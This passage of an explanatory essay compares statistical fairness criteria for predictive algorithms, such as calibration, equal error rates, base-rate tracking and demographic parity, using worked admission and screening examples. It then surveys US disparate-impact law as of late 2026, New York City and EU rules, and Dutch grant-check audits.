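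Hellman's remedy is to make predictions more accurate, using race or sex as inputs if necessary. Housing instability might predict reoffending better for white people than for Black people, and a race-blind algorithm can't take that into account. In the bell-curve model, the remedy only partly works. As the test improves, the differences in error rates between the groups shrink toward zero, but the ratio of the false-negative rate to the false-positive rate never becomes the same in both groups. In A, the ratio is always 1. In B, it is 27 with the weak test and about 5 with the strong one, and it approaches 4, the odds against completing in that group, as the test improves further.

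Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, denies that unequal error rates are unfair. Long imagines a teacher who grades two sections of 30 papers. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, the numbers are reversed. In each section, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 Bs in section 2, of which 4 are wrong. The teacher has therefore given a B to 2 of the 20 papers that deserved an A in section 1 (10%) and 4 of the 10 in section 2 (40%).

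Filbert, a student in section 2 who deserved an A, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because a B there had the same 20% chance of being wrong. Long argues that if no one has a reason to prefer being in the other group, no one has a complaint about unfairness between groups.

The teacher is not fully calibrated, since a grade of A is wrong 10% of the time in section 1 and 40% of the time in section 2. The argument can still hold, but only if the teacher would give Filbert's paper the same grade in either section. The entrance test meets this condition, because a capable applicant from group B who fails it would also be refused in group A with the same result. A larger share of B's capable applicants fail, but none of them would get in by changing groups.

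The weak bell-curve test doesn't meet the condition if the programme uses group membership. An applicant with a test result of 1 has a 73% chance of completing if they come from A and a 40% chance if they come from B. The programme admits the applicant from A and refuses the one from B, who therefore has good reason to wish they belonged to A. This applicant's complaint depends on whether it is fair to use group statistics as evidence about individuals, which Long treats, perhaps rightly, as a separate question.

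Long also offers an explanation of why equal error rates seem fair. If the programme knew exactly who was capable but had too few places, a fair lottery would give every capable person the same chance, and the groups' true-positive rates would match. In practice it doesn't know who is capable. If its score is calibrated and the groups' base rates differ, it can generally equalize the rates only by admitting some people in one group while refusing people in the other who are just as likely to complete the programme.

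### People, coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) uses one example to argue against nearly all the criteria. Each person receives a random coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, and is assigned at random to one of two rooms. The predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 1/2. No one could predict better, and the predictor ignores the rooms.

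Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the share of heads among coins with the same label exactly equals that label, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Average score, people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
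| Average score, people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Negative predictive value | 87.5% | 60% |
| False-positive rate / false-negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| All errors | 20% | 40% |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads / actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Although the base rates are equal, the predictor violates ten criteria, one for each row after the first, because the labels are more informative in room A (R² = 0.375) than in room B (R² = 0.04). It still satisfies calibration within groups because each score is the true chance. Hedden concludes that none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness, but that calibration may be necessary.

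Hedden concedes that rooms are very unlike races or sexes, which have histories of oppression and influence people's features. Hertweck, Viganò, Heitz and Loi reply that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints, an argument Hertweck (2023) summarizes in *People are not coins*. In another reply, quoted by Stewart, Di Bello and Gong (2023) argue that violating such a constraint may be innocent when scores match the true chances but unfair under realistic conditions, when they don't.

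These replies are reasonable grounds for not reading too much into the rooms example. But the claim that a fair predictor must always have equal error rates is still false, because one clear counterexample refutes it. Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can still be evidence of unfairness, and that the strength of this evidence depends on what else is known about the groups.

An auditor would want to know whether anyone could have predicted better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone (2023) consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and could be improved without unreasonably compromising predictions for others. No one can improve on the labels in room B, but the training programme might be able to buy a better test for group B, and its applicants could fairly complain if it didn't try.

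### One risk threshold for everyone

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* argues for estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using group membership where it helps, and then applying one threshold to everyone, so that people with the same risk get the same decision. The original entrance test already works this way.

Calibration matters to this position because judges who rely on a miscalibrated score can apply different standards to different groups without anyone noticing. In Long's example, a risk score of 8 means an 80% chance of re-arrest for white defendants but only 60% for Black defendants. If judges detain everyone who scores 8, they accept a 20% chance of wrongly detaining a white defendant and a 40% chance of wrongly detaining a Black one. Similarly, a gender-neutral score overstates women's risk, because women are less likely to commit a future violent crime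 than men with similar records. Wisconsin has adopted separate tools for men and women for this reason.

Even a calibrated score can be deliberately crude. Suppose the programme wanted to keep B out and threw away that group's test results. Everyone in B would score 0.2, which is calibrated, and a threshold of 1/2 would exclude them all, including the 160 capable people who had passed. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* compares this strategy to redlining, in which a bank judges applicants by their neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. The single-threshold rule forbids this because it requires the most accurate estimates available, but an auditor who has only the scores and outcomes can't tell whether the programme followed the rule.

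Weak evidence creates a harder problem, even when the scores are honest. With the weak bell-curve test, the programme discards no information and still refuses 81% of the capable applicants in B. It holds everyone to the same probability of completing, but applicants from B need a much higher test result to reach it, which they might reasonably call a double standard.

Defenders can answer that ignoring the group also creates a double standard. The group-blind cut-off admits people from B with a 32% chance of completing and refuses people from A with a 60% chance. Hedden considers a version of the rooms example in which the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that those in room A land heads 10% of the time and those in room B 30%. A predictor must then use the room or be miscalibrated. Hedden calls this a possible dilemma and is inclined to give up group-blindness first, though that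 seems easier to accept when the groups are rooms than when they are races.

Calibration also depends on which groups one checks. Suppose half of the 600 people in A who pass the entrance test have reliable childcare, and 270 of them would complete, compared with 210 of the other half. A score of 0.8 is right for the 600 as a whole, but too low for the first half, where 90% complete, and too high for the second, where 70% do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Hu (2025) uses this kind of problem to deny that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone. Stewart's result implies that only a perfect score would be calibrated for every grouping. Defenders of calibration therefore have to say which groups matter and why.

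Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, doubts that calibration is necessary even for the groups that matter. When people hire without algorithms, a lack of calibration does not strike us as unfair bias, and it is hard to see why algorithms should be held to a different standard. One could also conclude from the same comparison that ordinary hiring deserves more criticism than it gets. A related chapter, *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, concludes that we should be open in principle to later corrections for unequal false-positive rates.

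Liu and colleagues make the more practical point that ordinary training often produces calibration on its own, so calibration should satisfy only people who are already comfortable with unconstrained learning in the case at hand.

### Average scores that track base rates

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, defends a criterion first proposed in 2022. Base-rate tracking requires that

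average score in A − average score in B = p_A − p_B.

One criterion requires the gap in scores between groups to match the gap in their base rates. The gap in scores must be no larger, so that an algorithm treats groups differently only as far as they really differ. Eva argues that it must also be no smaller, because it would be unfair to predict that women reoffend about as often as men if their actual rate is much lower.

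The group-aware Bayes-optimal score tracks base rates exactly, because its average in each group equals that group's base rate. Stewart, Eva and colleagues prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (2024) that any score calibrated within groups does the same. The group-blind optimum may not track base rates; with the weak bell-curve test, its average differs between the groups by only about 6 points, although the base rates differ by 30.

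A score can also track base rates and be badly wrong. If the programme gave everyone in A a score of 0.7 and everyone in B a score of 0.4, the gap would be the required 30 points, but both groups' averages would be 20 points too high. Stewart and colleagues construct a similar example with two groups of three people. Eva also mentions a version that compares ratios instead of differences. These scores would fail it, because 0.7/0.4 is 1.75 and 0.5/0.2 is 2.5.

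Neither version depends on who gets which score. The programme could give a score of 0.8 to 200 people in B who failed the entrance test and 0.05 to everyone else in B, including the 200 who passed. The average would still be 0.2, but the programme would reject all its best applicants from B. This doesn't refute Eva's proposal, which treats base-rate tracking only as a necessary condition to be combined with other criteria, but it does mean that satisfying base-rate tracking is weak evidence of fairness.

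Replacing calibration with this weaker condition doesn't remove the conflict with equal errors. Let f be the average score among people who would drop out, and g the average shortfall from 1 among people who would complete. A group's average score then exceeds its base rate by

f − p(f + g).

If f and g are both 0.05 in each group, the excess is 0 in A and 0.03 in B, so the score gap differs from the base-rate gap by 3 percentage points. When f and g are the same in both groups, the excesses can be equal only if the base rates are equal or if f and g are both zero, which means perfect prediction. Stewart and colleagues thus show that the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues holds under a weaker assumption.

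Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, weaken calibration differently, to a condition they call spanning. It requires only that each group's base rate lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group, as they explain in *Spanning in and Spacing out?* (2024), a reply to Eva. Suppose the programme uses the better test, with 5% error rates in both groups, and gives a score of 0.95 to everyone who passes and 0.05 to everyone who fails. These scores satisfy both spanning and equalized odds. But only 83% of the people in B who pass would complete the programme, so 0.95 is much too high for them, and spanning doesn't rule this out.

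The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different objection to Eva: fairness sometimes means ignoring real differences. Airports screen everyone's bags, although some passengers pose more risk than others, and many people would find it less fair to screen only the riskier ones. But this objection is about how to treat people, and an airport could screen everyone whatever risk scores it gave them.

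### Equal selection rates

The arguments for demographic parity are the reasons already given for leaving the outcome out of the formula. Discrimination may have left group B with worse schooling, the records may undercount its successes, and a place on the course is a benefit regardless of an applicant's predicted success.

Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of bias encode the decision-maker's interests because they treat any departure from maximum profit as bias. Kasy would study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare, both between and within groups. Zhang (2022), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, argues that most prominent criteria equalize some form of accuracy and that this isn't enough for equal justice. Zhang turns to relational equality, the idea that people should relate to one another as equals.

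These are serious objections to relying on error rates alone, but they don't by themselves justify requiring parity, which permits careless selection within a group. Hardt and colleagues point out that this can happen without ill will when a developer has little data on that group. If the programme filled B's places at random, 80% of the people it admitted from B would drop out.

If dropping out costs people fees and lost wages, the careless policy could leave B worse off than before, and employers might hold the 80% dropout rate against later applicants. A parity rule with careful selection inside each group avoids this, but still makes the extra mistakes already described. Someone who values parity because it spreads benefits should count completions, earnings or whatever the benefit is, since equal admissions can lead to very unequal results.

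Hedden suggests responding to unjust causes by changing something other than the algorithm. A congestion charge takes a larger share of income from poor drivers, but a city can cut poor people's taxes instead of scrapping or complicating the charge. Likewise, a government could improve B's schools and leave the admissions test alone. Hedden admits that such changes may be politically impossible, and that the people who design algorithms rarely control taxes or schools. In that case, changing an otherwise fair algorithm may be the best available option. An admissions office that can't fix B's schools could use this argument to support a lower threshold.

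### Predictions, allocations and the cost of a mistake

Some of these disputes seem easier to resolve if we distinguish criteria for predictions from criteria for allocations. Hedden assesses predictions and accepts that someone may use a fair prediction unfairly. Hellman is mainly interested in how people use scores. The programme could keep a calibrated score and still set different thresholds for different groups when allocating places.

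Long imagines a government that uses COMPAS to find people at high risk of re-arrest and give them cash. The false-positive rates would be the same as in the detention debate, about 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, but a false positive would now be a person who gets money. To equalize the rates, the government would have to raise the threshold for Black people or lower it for white people. Which group has a complaint therefore depends on how the scores are used, not just on the error rates.

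The separation isn't complete, because a belief may wrong someone even before anyone acts on it. Hedden mentions the Black historian John Hope Franklin, who was hosting a dinner at a club in 1995 when a woman handed him her coat check and asked him to fetch her coat. If she relied on the racial mix of guests and staff, her statistics may have been right, but many people would still object to her assumption. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people, which depends on the organization and politics around it.

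*Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (Loi and Heitz, 2022) argues that, for allocations, the choice between calibration and equal error rates depends on how people's interests are tied to the scores. Long offers a more direct method of setting thresholds according to the harm each mistake does. If mistakes are worse for members of one group, that group should have a different threshold, whatever its base rate.

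Suppose we use the weak bell-curve test, and refusing a capable person from B does twice as much harm as admitting someone who drops out, perhaps because people in B have fewer other routes into work. The threshold for B becomes 1/(1 + 2), or about 33%. The share of B's capable applicants who get in rises from 19% to 42%, and the false-positive rate rises from 3% to 12%. Equal opportunity would set almost the same threshold for B, 32%, but it would also raise A's from 50% to 65%, which the assumption about harm in B does not justify.

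Someone still has to decide which harms count. Harms to the applicant are the easiest to justify including. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* also allows that a bank might use different lending standards to improve the long-run distribution of wealth, or that a university might use different admissions standards because a diverse student body benefits everyone.

### Admission, detention and screening

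Mistakes fall on different people in different settings, which affects how much each rate matters.

| | Admission to a course | Detention before trial | Medical screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive decision | A place | Jail | A diagnostic test |
| Who bears a false positive | The person who drops out, the programme, and anyone who lost the place | The defendant, their family and their community | The patient |
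| Who bears a false negative | The capable applicant | Possible victims and the courts | The patient |

Equal opportunity is most persuasive for admission. Capable applicants all want a place, and each group's true-positive rate is the share of its capable applicants who get one. The programme can come close to equal opportunity with little sacrifice if its tests are accurate, but if they are weak, it has to either turn away some capable applicants from A because it has poor information about B, or turn away most of B's capable applicants. Lowering the threshold for B alone is easier to justify when places are plentiful. When they are scarce, each extra admission from B displaces someone from A with a better chance of completing, and the programme needs a reason it could give that person.

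Pretrial detention sets defendants' interests against other people's. The false-positive rate seems the natural measure because it shows how often harmless people are detained. Long accepts that this rate can matter indirectly. When many harmless members of a community are in jail, each further detention may do more damage, which would justify a higher threshold for detention. If wrongful detention did twice as much harm in one group as in the other, and wrongful detention and wrongful release were otherwise equally bad, the threshold for that group would rise from 1/2 to 2/3.

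This adjustment might well narrow the racial gap in false-positive rates, but there is no reason to expect it to make the rates equal. A court that aimed only for equality could be misled, because the false-positive rate also falls when police arrest more low-risk people. Other checks on the scores are also useful. Crespo, Rando and colleagues report in *Reevaluating COMPAS* (2023) that COMPAS violates base-rate tracking. All these tests use re-arrest as a measure of crime, and it may be a poor one. Long adds that the fairest course is often to abolish a practice rather than adjust it, and thinks this is plausibly true of most pretrial detention.

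In *medical screening*, an unnecessary test and a missed disease usually harm the same person, the patient. If those harms are similar across groups, a single threshold on an accurate, group-aware score serves each patient's interests. In the diabetes example, a single threshold meant screening a larger share of Asian Americans without diabetes than of White Americans without it. To equalize those rates, doctors would have to turn away some Asian patients who would benefit from a test, or test some White patients who wouldn't.

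Different thresholds would again be justified if errors did more harm in one group, for instance because its members had worse access to treatment after a late diagnosis. If the score missed more disease in one group because doctors had recorded less about those patients, the complaint would be about the poor information, and the first remedy would be to collect more. When a hospital has too few nurses for everyone who would benefit, as in the extra-help programmes that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, patients compete for places much as applicants do. Sick patients in each group then have a claim to a similar chance of getting a place.

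## Which rates discrimination law compares

The training programme, like most employers and lenders, knows whom it selected but not how the people it refused would have done. Discrimination law and official audits therefore usually begin with selection rates and address who deserved selection later.

### The four-fifths guideline

In 1978, four US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which tell employers how to check their hiring tests. Under the best-known provision, federal enforcement agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact if the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is below 80% "of the rate for the group with the highest rate" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

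Suppose an employer runs the training programme, and A and B are racial groups. The perfect predictor admits 20% of B and 50% of A, a ratio of 0.4, so the guideline flags it even though every decision was correct. The ratio is 0.33 for the original entrance test and 0.46 for the better test, which has equal error rates.

A perfect predictor's ratio of selection rates equals the ratio of the base rates, so it would pass only if B's base rate were at least 40%. With the actual base rates, the programme would have to make at least 200 deliberate mistakes to reach 0.8. It would make the fewest by admitting another 200 people from B, all of whom would drop out.

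The guideline is a rule of thumb that allows for sample size. If the programme had ten applicants from each group and admitted five from A and three from B, the ratio would be 0.6, but one more admission from B would raise it to 0.8. With 10,000 applicants in each group, rates of 50% and 41% would pass, although a difference of 900 people would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The guideline lets agencies overlook the first disparity and pursue the second.

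### Justifying a flagged disparity

A low ratio opens an inquiry and does not settle it. The inquiry concerns disparate impact, meaning a neutral practice that excludes one group more than another, whatever the employer intended. The Supreme Court first recognised such claims in 1971, in a case against Duke Power. The company required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Congress wrote the procedure into Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out its three steps:

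1. The challenger shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the challenger can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

None of these steps mentions base rates, but the second and third largely establish whether a base-rate difference explains the gap. With the perfect predictor, the programme can show that everyone it admits completes the course. The challenger can't offer an equally accurate alternative with a smaller gap, because any smaller gap requires mistakes. The programme should win, provided completing the course matters for the job and the records are accurate.

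The entrance test is more vulnerable to challenge. The programme can show that 80% of those who pass would complete it, against 5% of those who fail. But the challenger can point to the better test, which makes 100 mistakes instead of 220 and narrows the selection gap from 40 points to 27. If the better test costs no more, the programme could lose for refusing to use it, even though the guideline would flag that test too.

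A base-rate difference is not a defence by itself. Suppose the programme admitted only people with internet access at home, who make up 50% of A and 20% of B, and that access had nothing to do with completing the course within either group. The selection rates would match the base rates exactly, yet within each group the programme would be choosing at random between people who would complete the course and people who would not. A study that combined the two groups might seem to support the rule, because 41% of those admitted would complete, compared with 32% of those refused. A study that checked each group separately would find no gap, because the combined gap arises only from A having both more internet access and a higher completion rate.

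### The American rules in late 2026

The federal government has been withdrawing from this framework since April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The order aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). In December 2025, the Justice Department rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal money, saying that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination.

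The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has also decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, denounced the agency's new enforcement plan and cited the growing use of AI tools in employment decisions.

The government's position changed most on June 9, 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued that employers who face liability for unequal results will make race-based decisions to avoid it. The worry has some basis, since an employer could remove the flag by making the 200 deliberate mistakes above, without studying its test.

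The opinion reinterprets each of the three steps. First, the challenger must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity. Second, aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are presumed job-related, and only practices with "no plausible job-relatedness" can create liability. Third, any alternative must work equally well, taking cost into account. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) describes this alternative less strictly, as a different practice that would meet the employer's needs without the same unjustified harm.

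Under the 1978 Guidelines, an employer whose test has an adverse impact normally needs a validation study, which compares the test with job performance or with the work itself. An objection in the opinion is that one type of study has 34 "essential" documentation requirements. But if no such study were required, the home-internet rule might survive. The programme could plausibly say that students with internet access find the coursework easier, and no one would have to check whether this was true.

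The opinion has not changed the statute and, as Crowell & Moring note, lacks the force of law. A lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* says that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims. Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* adds that such claims remain available under state law. The opinion also does not address age discrimination, so it doesn't cover disparities like those in the callback experiment.

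The government's personnel office, OPM, also removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations. In October 2026 the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal histories (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The agency's agenda projected final action on the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review, but no final rule seems to have followed by early December. The four-fifths guideline therefore appears to remain in the regulations, though the EEOC is unlikely to enforce it.

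Even calculating selection rates requires records of people's group membership. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed a rule that would end the workforce demographic reports that employers file with the agency. Seyfarth reports that the commissioners voted 2–1 and that Kotagal argued that disparate-impact analyses and employers' own checks depend on such data. Colorado has passed a law that keeps a reporting duty in place whatever the federal government does.

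### Different thresholds for different groups

Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This rules out most of the adjustments that equalize selection or error rates. An employer can't lawfully set a 65% threshold for A and a 32% threshold for B, or select a random 87% of those who pass in one racial group and everyone who passes in the other. The same ban applies to a group-aware score, even if its only purpose is accuracy. The ban covers employment, so it doesn't determine what a hospital may do when it screens patients for diabetes.

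An employer can still choose which test to use and where to set a single cut-off for everyone, but its reasons can make the choice unlawful. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

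The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. This is hard to reconcile with the third step, under which an employer may be liable for refusing an equally accurate test with a smaller racial gap when a challenger proposes it. An employer that looks for such a test itself may be accused of acting because of race. The safest course is probably to look for the most accurate test and record accuracy as the reason. In the running example, that test would also narrow the gap.

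### New York City and the European Union

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor reports an impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. This ratio is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The perfect predictor would have ratios of 1.0 for A and 0.4 for B. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, subject to other discrimination law.

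If a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can understate the disparity when an employer takes only the top scorers. With the weak bell-curve test and equal-sized groups, the ratio of the two groups' shares is about 0.80 when the cutoff is the median but 0.53 when the cutoff admits the top 5% of applicants.

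EU law has no equivalent of the 80% figure. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000, and similar directives for sex, age and other grounds, prohibit indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A court would first consider whether admission rates of 20% and 50% amount to such a disadvantage, and then whether selecting people by expected completion is justified. On paper, "necessary" is a stricter standard than business necessity in the American opinion, where it means little more than usefulness. The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems, including hiring tools, to examine their data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but it doesn't prescribe a rate to compare.

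### The Dutch student-grant checks

Bargh and colleagues, at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, describe a review of checks on whether students were eligible for their government grants. The review used a test called demographic population representativity, which requires each group's share of the people selected to equal its share of the population. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends the same test when officials use profiling to choose people for investigation.

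The test is demographic parity in another form. Suppose 10,000 students hold grants, of whom 2,500 belong to a minority, and officials check 1,000 students, of whom 400 belong to the minority. The minority makes up 25% of the students but 40% of those checked. Equivalently, officials check 16% of the minority and 8% of everyone else. In general,

share of those selected = share of the population × (group's selection rate / overall selection rate),

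so the two shares are equal only when the group's selection rate equals the overall rate.

Officials can apply the representativity test without knowing who misused a grant. Like any parity test, it can mislead when base rates differ, so Bargh and colleagues urge officials to examine base rates first. If 16% of the minority students and 8% of the others had misused their grants, a selection that included every student who broke the rules and no one else would fail the test.

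Those base rates are hard to find because officials usually learn the truth only about people they have checked. Suppose two groups of 5,000 students each have a misuse rate of 5%. Officials checked 1,000 random students in the first group and found 50 cases, and checked 200 random students in the second and found 10. Recorded misuse is 1% of the first group and 0.2% of the second, a fivefold difference that comes entirely from how many students officials checked. Dividing by the number of students checked gives the correct 5% for both groups, but only because the checks were random. If officials had instead checked 200 students in the second group whom someone had reported, they might have found 40 cases, a rate of 20%.

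An agency that took base rates from such files could use the results of its past profiling to justify more profiling. Bargh and colleagues advise caution about criteria that depend on outcomes when the records come from past human decisions. Random checks would give better evidence. By checking 1,000 students in each group, the agency could estimate a 5% misuse rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, but it would have to investigate about 950 honest students per group. Until it has such evidence, a failed representativity test is a good reason to investigate the selection method, even if the old files show a difference in base rates.

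### The 80% figure in fairness software

In some of the software toolkits that apply a range of 80% to 125% to error rates, the range comes from disparate-impact law. Camp cites a 2024 paper in which Watkins and Chen call this borrowing "epistemic trespassing". The criticism seems fair, because the legal guideline concerns selection rates. An employer that fails it can also still justify its test, but a toolkit that simply labels a model unfair leaves out that step. When a model fails, some toolkits can correct it by setting a separate threshold for each group, which an American employer can't lawfully do to equalize hiring by race or sex.
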